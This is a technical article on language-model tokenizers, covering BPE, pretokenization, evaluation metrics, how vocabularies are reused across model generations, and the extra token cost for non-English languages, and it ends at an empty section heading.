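# How tokenizer choices carry over from one language model generation to the next

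## What is a tokenizer, and when does it become fixed?

A tokenizer is the program that turns text into numbers for a language model and turns the model's numbers back into text. It uses a fixed list of text pieces, called the vocabulary. Each piece is a token and has its own number. In an example from Hugging Face's guide *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), the tokenizer of a small open model splits "Hello world" into "Hello" and " world" (the space belongs to the second token) and outputs the numbers 9906 and 1917. The model receives only these numbers, not the letters.

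Developers settle the vocabulary before they train the model. Many projects reuse an existing tokenizer by default, as Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues observe in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026). A vocabulary can therefore outlive the model it was built for, and any effects it has on prices, context length, ability or safety training carry over to the next model.

### Why the alphabet has to be finite

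A neural network predicts what comes next by scoring every item on a list, which must be finite because designers set the size of the network's arrays in advance. A list of words works poorly because, however long it is, new text will keep bringing in words outside it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the usual rule of thumb that the number of different words in a text grows a little faster than the square root of its length. It can also be hard to decide where words begin and end in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between them. One short Chinese sentence about a basketball player reaching the finals has three words by one linguistic standard and five by another.

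Characters are easier to define. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's scripts, includes more than 150,000. Computers mostly store them in UTF-8, an encoding that uses one to four bytes per character. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, ñ takes two, most Chinese characters take three and an emoji usually takes four. Each byte has one of 256 possible values, so a list of those values covers text in any script. But a page becomes thousands of bytes, and a model needs more computation for longer inputs. Some models read bytes anyway and try to reduce computation in other ways.

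Subwords are between bytes and words in size. A common word gets its own token, and a rare word becomes a string of shorter tokens. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, applied subwords to neural translation. Systems at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce any word outside them. The paper adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression algorithm from 1994, and BPE is still the usual way to build a vocabulary.

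### Byte-pair encoding, merge by merge

BPE starts from single characters or bytes, counts all adjacent pairs in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting. In a toy corpus from Sennrich and colleagues, "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A dot marks the end of each word. The starting vocabulary is the ten letters in these words plus the dot.

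| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | Words that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · and w i d es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · and w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· and w i d est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo w · and lo w e r · |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low · and low e r · |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne w est· |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new est· |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |

After eight merges, the vocabulary has 19 entries and the corpus has shrunk from 95 symbols to 36. "Newest" is now one token, but "widest" is still four because it was rarer. Training a real tokenizer repeats the same loop tens of thousands of times and produces a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 or more entries.

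Two details of the toy run matter in practice. First, three pairs (e + s, s + t and t + ·) tie at nine occurrences at the start, and the program has to pick one by some arbitrary rule. *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a Hugging Face course page, notes that its teaching code and Hugging Face's production library break ties differently and so get different vocabularies from the same text. Second, the vocabulary keeps "es", "est", "lo", "ne" and "new", even though they have been merged into longer tokens and no word in the corpus uses them any more. Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same thing with "safeguar", which was merged into "safeguard".

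To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the learned merges in the order it learned them. For example, the word "lowest" does not appear in the corpus. Merges 1 to 3 turn its ending into "est·", merges 4 and 5 build "low", and no other merge applies, so the word becomes two tokens, "low" and "est·". The tokenizer does not use frequencies in the new text, so the same text always produces the same tokens.

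The tokenizer could not encode "fewest" because the corpus has no letter f. Older tokenizers replace text they cannot encode with an "unknown" token. OpenAI's GPT-2 avoided this problem by starting from the 256 byte values instead of from characters, and most later tokenizers do the same. They can encode any string and recover the original text exactly. A small drawback is that a merge can stop partway through a multi-byte character, which leaves tokens that are not valid text on their own.

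The vocabulary usually allows many ways to split a text besides the one the merges produce. With the 19 toy entries, there are twelve ways to split "lowest". One is "lo", "w", "est·", and another is the plain letters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) defines the valid segmentations of a text as all the token sequences that decode to it, and the canonical segmentation as the one the tokenizer returns. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. Models train almost exclusively on canonical segmentations, so any other segmentation is unfamiliar input, even when the sentence itself is common in the training data.

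The main alternative to BPE is the unigram method, which starts with a large set of candidate tokens and shrinks it, whereas BPE starts with a small set and adds to it. The unigram method gives each token a probability and removes those that contribute least to the likelihood of the corpus. To encode a text, it picks the most probable segmentation.

### Pretokenization

The toy corpus was already split into words, so no merge could join the end of one word to the beginning of the next. A real tokenizer does this splitting in a separate step called pretokenization, normally with a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes how the program starts at the left, cuts off the longest stretch that fits the pattern, and repeats with the rest. BPE then runs inside each stretch, so pretokenization determines which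 strings can become tokens. In *TokEval*, a study of how to evaluate tokenizers, Meister (2026) counts pretokenization as a highly influential choice for this reason.

Suppose that in the toy text every "newest" stands directly before "low" or "lower". If the developer keeps the rule against merging across spaces, the ninth merge is low + ·, which occurs five times. If the developer lifts the rule after the eighth merge, the ninth merge is instead newest· + low, which occurs six times and produces a token that spans two words. SuperBPE, a published method, also performs ordinary merges first and merges across spaces afterwards. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, describes a tokenizer trained in the same two stages.

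Such tokenizers are still the exception. Most pretokenization patterns are variants of the one in GPT-2 and split text at spaces, digits and English contractions, according to *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025). A model that inherits a tokenizer also inherits its pattern, which can split numbers in odd ways. The pattern that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o takes digits in groups of up to three from the left, so that 1234567 becomes 123, 456, 7, as *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) illustrates. Meta's Llama 3.1 does the same, and *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows it splitting 1000000 into 100, 000, 0. The vocabulary also contains the tokens for 1, 000, 000, the grouping a person would use, but the pattern never produces that split, so it is a non-canonical segmentation.

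### Where the numbers meet the weights

The vocabulary enters the model in two places. The embedding matrix has one row per token, and each row is a list of learned values, often several thousand of them. Token number 9906 selects row 9906, and that row is all the network receives for "Hello". At the other end stands the output matrix, again with one row per token. After processing the context, the network arrives at a vector h of the same width as a row. The product of h with the row wₜ of token t is that token's score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

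p(t) = exp(h · wₜ) / Σᵥ exp(h · wᵥ)

The softmax, which turns a model's output scores into probabilities, sums over the whole vocabulary. Some models use a single matrix to embed input tokens and compute output scores, while others use separate ones. Either way, a larger vocabulary means more weights to store.

The numbers are arbitrary labels. If you swap the numbers of "Hello" and " world" and also swap the matching rows in both matrices, the model computes exactly what it did before. If you swap only the numbers, it processes "Hello world" as " worldHello", and the same kind of error occurs wherever either token appears.

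That gives a precise answer to the question of when a tokenizer becomes fixed. The order of events is as follows.

1. Developers collect a tokenizer corpus. It can be small: Meister used 10 GB of text for each custom tokenizer. Its mix of languages and subjects need not match the text on which the model will later train.
2. They choose a pretokenization rule and a vocabulary size and run BPE. Out come the merge list and the vocabulary, with a number for every token.
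3. Pretraining begins. The developers encode the training text into token numbers, fill the matrices with random values, and let training adjust them.
4. Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them.
5. In deployment, users' text passes through the same tokenizer, and providers commonly charge by the token.

The tokenizer becomes fixed at the first weight update in step 3. Before that, all rows are random and interchangeable, so a developer can renumber or replace the vocabulary and only has to encode the training text again. After that, each row holds what the model has learned about one particular token, and the layers between the matrices have adapted to those rows, so nobody can reassign a token number without also changing weights.

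Adding tokens is less drastic than reassigning them. The documentation for *tiktoken*, OpenAI's tokenizer library, shows how to extend an existing vocabulary with two markers for the start and end of a chat message. The markers get the numbers 100264 and 100265, and all earlier tokens keep theirs. The new tokens are useful only once the model has trained embedding rows for them.

Mistakes in the vocabulary become fixed at the same moment. Alqahtani and colleagues mention fragments of web code, encoding errors and control characters that enter from a badly cleaned tokenizer corpus and persist through training and deployment. Problems also arise when a string is common in the tokenizer corpus (step 1) but hardly occurs in the training text (step 3). Its embedding row then stays close to its random starting values, which produces an under-trained token, a valid entry that the model has learned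 little or nothing about.

### Bytes per token, token premium and bits per byte

Comparisons between tokenizers rest on a few simple measures. Bytes per token gives the average amount of text in one token:

bytes per token = bytes in the text ÷ tokens in the text

Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from the SuperBPE work in which a 40-byte text takes 13 tokens with ordinary BPE and 7 with SuperBPE, or 3.1 and 5.7 bytes per token. OpenAI says its own tokenizers average about 4 bytes per token in practice. Bytes per token is hard to compare across scripts, because UTF-8 uses three bytes for a Chinese character and one for an English letter.

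For languages, therefore, the better comparison uses the same content in translation:

token premium = tokens for the text in a language ÷ tokens for the same content in English

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the GPT-4o tokenizer splits a sentence from a plantain recipe into 33 tokens in Spanish and 18 in English, or 1.83 times as many in Spanish. The Spanish version has only two more words (16 against 14), so most of the difference comes from the tokenizer breaking ordinary words such as "hondo" (deep) into pieces. One sentence is weak evidence about a language, so serious estimates use large collections of parallel translations.

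Bits per byte (BPB) measures how well a model predicts text. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, in bits if the logarithm has base 2. Then

bits per byte = total loss in bits ÷ bytes in the text = tokens per byte × average loss per token

Suppose one model uses the BPE tokenizer and another uses SuperBPE, and each has a total loss of 40 bits on the 40-byte text. Both score 1.0 bits per byte, but their losses per token are 40/13 = 3.1 bits and 40/7 = 5.7 bits. The SuperBPE model looks nearly twice as bad per token because its loss is divided among fewer, longer tokens, even though both models gave the text the same probability.

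Loss per token fails as a way to compare models with different vocabulary sizes, even before training. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) consider an untrained model that gives each of its V tokens the same probability. Its loss per token is log V, or 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 and 17.6 bits for one of 200,000. The model with the smaller vocabulary has the lower loss, although neither model has learned anything.

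The total loss counts only the canonical segmentation, although the model also assigns some probability to other ways of splitting the same text. The resulting error is small. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language model fit, cites work that found it is typically below 0.5%, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) likewise found that the canonical segmentation's probability is very close to that of the text as a whole.

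Papers disagree on how far to trust BPB for comparing models with different tokenizers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends it as independent of the tokenizer. *Paloma* says it is most rigorous to give all models in an experiment the same vocabulary, and that BPB is the best compromise when that is impossible. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) is the strictest, treating the tokenizer as part of the model. On that view, even scores per character or per word are comparable only between models that share a tokenizer.

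Schaeffer and Koyejo side with the sceptics, and their argument is hard to refute. If two untrained models each guess uniformly over 200,000 tokens on the same 40-byte text as before, the BPE model scores 13 × 17.6 / 40 = 5.7 bits per byte and the SuperBPE model 3.1, though neither has learned anything. On a real English corpus, the gap between two such tokenizers was 0.88 bits per byte. The advantage comes from the vocabulary, which is built from real text and so encodes common strings in fewer bits even before any training. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no replacement metric can avoid the problem entirely. If a metric gives the best score only to the true distribution of text, and the same score to any two models with the same predictions, it cannot also give all untrained models the same score.

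BPB measures how many bits a given model and tokenizer together need to encode a text, which is different from how well the model performs tasks. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared BPB with scores on four benchmarks for 85 versions of one 24-layer network, which Meister had trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. The correlations ran from +0.02 for English grammar to −0.30 for school mathematics, whereas a strong link would give a correlation near −1. Noise explains some of that weakness, since the scores varied across tokenizers by only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they vary from run to run. But the grammar test was the least noisy of the four, and its correlation was practically zero. A modest difference in BPB between models with different tokenizers is therefore poor evidence about which is more capable.

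## How long have tokenizers lasted, and who has reused whose?

Some tokenizers have lasted several model generations and others only one. Developers of open-weight models have to release the tokenizer along with the weights, so anyone can compare tokenizers from one model to the next. The evidence on closed models is less complete. OpenAI publishes its vocabularies, and its *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) lists which models use them. Anthropic does not publish the current Claude vocabulary, but it runs a service that counts the tokens in any text. It also states in *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* that Fable 5.1 has the same tokenizer as Fable 5.

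Outsiders have filled some of the gaps by counting tokens themselves. The web-development company Playcode counted the tokens in 16 texts with the tokenizers of several leading models for *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* (2026). Silfverström (2026), in *The Nordic token tax*, sent 3,000 translated sentences to the newest models of nine labs.

The table lists the latest model confirmed to use each vocabulary, though newer models may use it too. The rows for open models are based on the developers' model files and reports.

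| Developer | Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | First model | Latest confirmed model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt2, also called r50k_base | 50,257 | GPT-2 (Feb 2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | p50k_base | 50,281 | Codex (2021) | text-davinci-003 (Nov 2022) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | cl100k_base | 100,277 | text-embedding-ada-002 (Dec 2022) | GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024) | OpenAI |
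| OpenAI | o200k_base | 200,019 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | OpenAI, Playcode |
| Anthropic | older Claude tokenizer | undisclosed | unconfirmed | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | Playcode |
| Anthropic | newer Claude tokenizer | undisclosed | a successor of Opus 4.6 (2026) | Fable 5.1 (2026) | Playcode, Anthropic |
| Google | Gemma | about 256,000 | Gemma (Feb 2024) | Gemma 2 (June 2024) | model reports |
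| Google | Gemini 2.0 | about 262,000 | Gemini 2.0 (Dec 2024) | Gemma 3 (Mar 2025) | model report |
| Google | Gemini 3 | unconfirmed | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026) | Playcode |
| Meta | Llama | 32,000 | Llama (Feb 2023) | Llama 2 (July 2023) | model files |
| Meta | Llama 3 | 128,256 | Llama 3 (Apr 2024) | Llama 3.3 (Dec 2024) | model files |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 202,048 | Llama 4 (Apr 2025) | Llama 4 | model files |
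| Alibaba | Qwen | about 151,600 | Qwen (Aug 2023) | Qwen3 (Apr 2025) | model reports |
| Alibaba | newer Qwen | 248,320 with padding | Qwen3.5 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.8 (2026) | model files |
| Mistral | Tekken | about 131,000 | Mistral NeMo (July 2024) | Mistral Large 4 (2026) | model files, Silfverström |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | about 100,000 | V2 (May 2024) | V2.5 (Sept 2024) | model reports |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | about 128,000 | V3 (Dec 2024) | V3.2 (Dec 2025) | model files |

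The Gemini 3 row is based on identical token counts for three Flash models. The Tekken row is based partly on the tokenizer's name, and Mistral could have changed vocabulary entries without changing the name.

### From GPT-2's vocabulary to o200k_base

GPT-2's vocabulary consists of the 256 byte values, 50,000 merges and an end-of-text marker. OpenAI reused it for GPT-3 under the name r50k_base. *TiktokenTests.cs*, part of the test code for Microsoft's tokenizer library, loads the same file for both models. For Codex, a family of programming models, OpenAI added 24 entries for runs of spaces and called the result p50k_base. Both versions usually split ordinary prose into the same tokens.

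The examples in OpenAI's guide show where the company extended a vocabulary and where it built a new one. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes the same five tokens, with the same numbers, in r50k_base and p50k_base. In cl100k_base it becomes six tokens with different numbers. o200k_base also uses six, but it splits the middle of the word into "est" and "ablishment" instead of "establish" and "ment", and most of the numbers differ from those in cl100k_base. So o200k_base is a new vocabulary, not an extension of cl100k_base. A Japanese birthday greeting in the same guide takes 14 tokens in r50k_base and p50k_base, 9 in cl100k_base and 8 in o200k_base.

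Sources differ slightly on the size of the o200k_base vocabulary. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives 200,019 entries, while *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a Rust version of OpenAI's library, lists 199,998 regular tokens and two special ones. The larger figure counts every token number in the range, including some that OpenAI left unassigned.

OpenAI dropped the cl100k_base vocabulary from its chat models when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, but kept it for its embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search.

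### Identifying a tokenizer from the bill

The strongest evidence on OpenAI's newer models comes from their bills. A provider charges for more than the user's text, because the software wraps each message in formatting. OpenAI's guide adds three tokens per message for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, plus three to open the reply. Suppose a text x has n(x) tokens and the formatting adds c. A long and a short text then cost n(long) + c and n(short) + c tokens, and subtracting one bill from the other removes c:

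difference between the bills = n(long) − n(short)

Playcode applied this method to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then compared the differences with counts from o200k_base. The differences matched the counts exactly for all three models. In an update, Playcode added GPT-6 Astra, which it verified on 5 September 2026.

Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because other tokenizers give different counts for the same text. On one 2,888-character file in TypeScript, a programming language, o200k_base produces 681 tokens. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes closest with 718, or 5% more. Gemini 3 Flash produces 788, and the two Claude tokenizers produce 898 and 1,178.

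The method cannot detect a change in special tokens, the markers that organise a conversation and that ordinary text never produces. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a variant of o200k_base called o200k_harmony. According to the changelog of *tiktoken 3.2.0* (2026), it has the same merges and pretokenization pattern but a different table of special tokens, with 15 named markers and 1,075 reserved places. Ordinary text therefore has the same number of tokens under both. Playcode's result shows that GPT-6 Astra uses the old merges, but not which special tokens it has.

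Raw token counts are much less reliable. Willison (2026) reports in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* that the same prompt was billed as 16 input tokens on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna, but 26 on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. Willison wondered whether Astra and Luna were closely related. Ten extra tokens of hidden formatting would explain the gap between Astra and Sol. A different tokenizer would not, since both models matched o200k_base in Playcode's test.

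The evidence on the rest of the GPT-6 family is thinner. Silfverström gives GPT-6.1's vocabulary as about 200,000 entries, which is consistent with o200k_base but doesn't prove that the list is the same. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers the changes developers have to make when moving to the new models, such as new reasoning settings and caching rules, and mentions no tokenizer change. That is weak evidence, since the guide might have left one out. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol came out on 17 November 2026, according to Real Python's benchmark of AI models, and nobody seems to have published a paired count for them or for Gemini 4.

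### A failed prediction about OpenAI's next base model

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a LessWrong forum user pointed out that OpenAI's tokenizer library listed it under o200k_base, the tokenizer GPT-4o uses, and took this as a sign that the two models had the same base model (the model before post-training). Others replied that a tokenizer is not a base model. One of them put the chance that the two models shared a base at 4% to 5%.

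The first user then made a narrower claim, that GPT-5 could not be the large new base model OpenAI was thought to be working on, because that model would almost certainly have a new tokenizer. A commenter in the same exchange also expected a new tokenizer, because the old vocabulary wasted entries on whole phrases of Chinese spam and OpenAI would probably train on new kinds of text, such as video captions. The commenter would be "shocked" if the next base model kept o200k_base.

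As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI did keep o200k_base for a new base model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, calls GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first new scale-up in pretraining since GPT-4.5, and GPT-5.5 is one of the models that matched o200k_base exactly. The tokenizer match was measured directly, but the claim about the base model is less certain because it comes from an outside analyst.

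GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, was probably a counterexample even before the exchange. According to a reply in *Tokenizer*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, every chat model since GPT-4o uses o200k_base, which would include GPT-4.5.

GPT-6 Astra provides similar evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model partly to large investments in pretraining, and OpenAI's specifications page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. The model probably has a new base, though further training of an old one can also move the cutoff forward. Either way, the model knows about events up to almost two years after OpenAI released its vocabulary. A name that became common in that time has no token of its own unless the string was already frequent.

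### What counts as keeping a tokenizer

Much of tokenizers' apparent durability comes from developers building several releases on the same base model. An OpenAI developer said in a 2025 interview that the full-size GPT-4.1 came from new mid-training and post-training on an older pretrained model, most likely GPT-4o. DeepSeek built V3.1 on the V3 base. In such cases the tokenizer comes with the weights, so counting each release as a separate decision to keep it would exaggerate how attached developers are to it.

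A new base model that keeps the old tokenizer is better evidence, because the developer could have changed the vocabulary. GPT-3 and Llama 2 are clear examples. Meta trained Llama 2 from scratch with the first Llama's 32,000-entry vocabulary. GPT-5.5 is another example if SemiAnalysis is right.

Developers can also keep an old vocabulary and add to it. Sometimes they add only special tokens, as in o200k_harmony. OpenAI did the same on a smaller scale with p50k_edit, which has the merges of p50k_base and three more markers for filling in the middle of a text. These additions don't change how ordinary text is split into tokens.

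Appending new merges to the end of the list changes how a tokenizer splits text, but the new merges can only join pieces that the old ones have left. In the toy vocabulary, a ninth merge, low + est·, would make "lowest" a single token, but it could not move the boundary to give "lo" and "west·". With the same pretokenization, an extended tokenizer therefore never produces more tokens than the original, and it cuts text only where the original did.

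### Borrowing between developers

Several organisations outside OpenAI reused GPT-2's vocabulary. The research group EleutherAI used it for GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, Meta for OPT in 2022, and the chip company Cerebras for Cerebras-GPT in 2023. These models were all trained from scratch by organisations that could have built their own vocabulary.

EleutherAI built its own tokenizer in 2022 for GPT-NeoX-20B. Its vocabulary was about the same size as GPT-2's, but it was trained on a different corpus and had entries for runs of spaces, which helps with code. EleutherAI reused it for Pythia, a family of models for research on how training works. The Allen Institute for AI then used it for the first OLMo in 2024, adding a few markers for masked personal data. The institute switched to the vocabulary of cl100k_base for OLMo 2 later that year.

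Meta also reused cl100k_base. Its report on Llama 3 describes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, with 100,000 from OpenAI's tokenizer and 28,000 added for languages other than English. Another 256 special tokens bring the total to 128,256. Llama 3 also uses OpenAI's pretokenization pattern, which is why Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, as cl100k_base already did before GPT-4o.

The first Qwen tokenizer also started from cl100k_base. Alibaba added entries for Chinese and other languages to the vocabulary and changed the rules so that the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits.

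Sometimes a model's token numbers show where its tokenizer came from. In Hugging Face's guide, SmolLM3 encodes "Hello" and " world" as 9906 and 1917, the same numbers that OpenAI's cl100k_base assigns. SmolLM3 uses the tokenizer of Llama 3.2, which takes most of its entries from OpenAI.

A vocabulary can keep appearing in new models after its original developer replaces it, because other developers reuse it. OpenAI replaced cl100k_base in its chat models in May 2024, but OLMo 2 adopted it that November and Microsoft's Phi-4 used it in December. Phi-4-mini, a smaller model in the same family from early 2025, uses o200k_base instead.

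### Typical lifetimes

Seven vocabularies in the table have both a known first model and a known successor in their developer's main line of models, counting GPT-2's vocabulary and its extension p50k_base as one.

| Vocabulary | Replaced by | Time until replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with p50k_base | cl100k_base, in GPT-3.5 Turbo (Mar 2023) | 49 months |
| Qwen | newer Qwen vocabulary (Feb 2026) | 30 months |
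| cl100k_base | o200k_base (May 2024) | 17 months |
| Llama | Llama 3 vocabulary (Apr 2024) | 14 months |
| Gemma | Gemma 3's version of the Gemini 2.0 vocabulary (Mar 2025) | 13 months |
| Llama 3 | Llama 4 vocabulary (Apr 2025) | 12 months |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek-V3 vocabulary (Dec 2024) | 7 months |

The median is 14 months, which underestimates the typical lifetime because it excludes vocabularies that are still in use. o200k_base had lasted 28 months as of its latest confirmed model, and Tekken had also passed two years. A more exact average would mean little, because there are so few cases and developers copy one another.

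The strongest example of a lasting tokenizer is OpenAI's o200k_base, which GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have all used. Meta's Llama 2 kept the first Llama's vocabulary, but Llama 3 and Llama 4 each introduced a new, larger one. Google and DeepSeek also changed theirs within about a year.

Version numbers are a poor guide to when a tokenizer will change. Claude's tokenizer changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and Playcode's texts became 15% to 39% longer in tokens while the price per token stayed the same. GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra kept the old merges, although each began a new numbered generation of OpenAI models.

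## How much more do some languages cost?

Because providers charge by the token, a language with a token premium of 2 costs twice as much as English for the same content. On current models, premiums run from about 1.3 for Swedish to more than 13 for Santali, a language of eastern India.

### Merges and bytes

Most of the text in a tokenizer corpus is usually English, so other languages get fewer merges, which is one cause of a premium. In an example from Silfverström, "meeting" is one token in GPT-6.1's vocabulary, while the Swedish "mötet" takes two, "mö" and "tet".

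The other cause is UTF-8, which uses two bytes for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter and three for most characters in Indian scripts, compared with one for an English letter. A byte-level tokenizer therefore needs two merges to assemble a Hindi letter before it can build syllables or words. If the corpus has too little text in a script, the tokenizer doesn't learn many of these merges, which leaves tokens smaller than a character. In Shan, a language of Myanmar, one word for "you" is a consonant with three diacritics, or four characters and 12 bytes. GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into 9 tokens, while the English "you" is one token.

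The Shan example comes from Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. They ran more than a dozen tokenizers on FLORES-200, a collection of about 2,000 sentences that human translators have put into 200 languages. Two of the models read plain characters and plain bytes, so their counts can be used to split a premium into three factors:

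token premium = ratio of characters × ratio of bytes per character × ratio of tokens per byte

Each ratio compares the language with English. The table's character ratios and premiums are published figures, and the two columns between them are calculated by division.

| Language | Characters | Bytes per character | Tokens per byte | Premium on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.18 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
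| Chinese (simplified) | 0.34 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.91 |
| Japanese | 0.44 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.30 |
| Bulgarian | 1.04 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.64 |
| Arabic | 0.88 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.04 |
| Burmese | 1.24 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 11.70 |
| Shan | 1.42 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.05 |

Chinese characters take three bytes each, but a Chinese text needs only a third as many characters as its English translation, so the two take roughly the same number of bytes. Burmese and Shan texts need more characters than English, nearly three times as many bytes per character, and more than three times as many tokens per byte.

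### The 2023 studies

Shan had the highest premium on GPT-4's vocabulary, at 15.05, and Portuguese came closest to English, at 1.48. Both premiums were higher on GPT-2's older vocabulary, at 18.76 for Shan and 1.94 for Portuguese. Petrov and colleagues also tested five tokenizers from models designed for many languages, and each had at least one language with a premium above 2.5. Reading bytes directly still left Shan with a premium of 3.94.

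*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined what users of OpenAI's API would pay in 22 languages. Languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, took up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script. On a news summarisation task, prompts and answers together cost about four times as much in Telugu and Amharic as in English, even though the instructions in the prompts were in English. The most expensive languages also tended to be those whose speakers could least afford the service.

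### Nordic languages in November 2026

Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Finnish are a mild test because they use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of text on the web. Klang, a company Silfverström co-founded, published *The Nordic token tax* on 2 November 2026. Klang sent about 1,000 sentences from FLORES-200 and about 2,000 from NTREX-128, a collection of translated news, to twelve models and compared the billed token counts. The table shows the FLORES premiums for one flagship model from each of the nine labs.

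| Model | Swedish | Norwegian | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.62 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.87 |
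| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

Premiums range from 32% to 68% for Swedish and from 56% to 100% for Finnish. The 95% confidence intervals extend one to three percentage points either side of each estimate. News text gave slightly lower premiums, from 29% to 64% for Swedish, so Klang's headline claim of "30% or more" for every model is a little too strong. The test sentences are public, so anyone with access to the models can repeat the count.

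Viking, an open model from 2024 built for Nordic text, needs only about 5% more tokens for Swedish than for English. Its vocabulary has almost ten times as many entries with å, ä or ö as OpenAI's. Mistral is a European lab, but its vocabulary has about the same number of entries with these letters as OpenAI's. It has about 50% more entries than OpenAI's with French letters such as é and ç.

A premium compares a tokenizer's token count for a language with its own count for English, so the table doesn't show which model uses the fewest tokens for Swedish. According to Playcode, English prose takes about 1.4 times as many tokens on Claude's newest tokenizer as on OpenAI's. If Opus 5.5 uses that tokenizer, a Swedish text takes 1.32 × 1.4 = 1.85 tokens on Claude for every token of the English original on GPT, compared with 1.35 on GPT-6.1. Claude would then need over a third more tokens for Swedish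 despite its lower premium. Viking's 5% premium may also understate how many tokens it uses compared with the large models, if it splits English into more tokens than they do.

### South Asia, South-East Asia and Africa

Premiums are much higher for many languages outside Europe. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) measured premiums for all 25 combinations of Indian language and script in FLORES-200. They work at Havon AI, a Mumbai company that developed a competing tokenizer, but they have released their code and raw counts.

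On GPT-4o's o200k_base, the median premium is 1.82. Hindi has the lowest at 1.57, and eight of the 25 languages are at 2.0 or above. Odia, the main language of a state with tens of millions of people, is at 5.01, almost three times as high as neighbouring Bengali (1.72). Santali, written in its own script, Ol Chiki, is at 13.72. A Latin alphabet doesn't guarantee a low premium, since Mizo uses one and its premium is between 1.8 and 2.1 on every tokenizer in the study.

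For South-East Asian languages, *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) reports premiums of 1.50 for Vietnamese and 8.10 for Shan on the same OpenAI vocabulary.

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, covers 20 African languages and reports a median premium of 1.88 on o200k_base, with 7.4 for Amharic and 8.92 for N'Ko, a script used in West Africa. Somide divides each language's tokens per word by the English figure, which overstates the premium for languages that pack more meaning into each word. Churchill and Skiena compare whole sentences and get 5.91 for Amharic. The two figures are consistent if the Amharic translations have about a fifth fewer words than the English sentences. The per-word measure distorts Somide's ranking of tokenizers less, because the word counts are the same for every tokenizer. Google's Gemma 4 has the lowest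 mean premium, 2.38, compared with 3.31 for GPT-4's vocabulary.

### What a new vocabulary removes and an old one preserves

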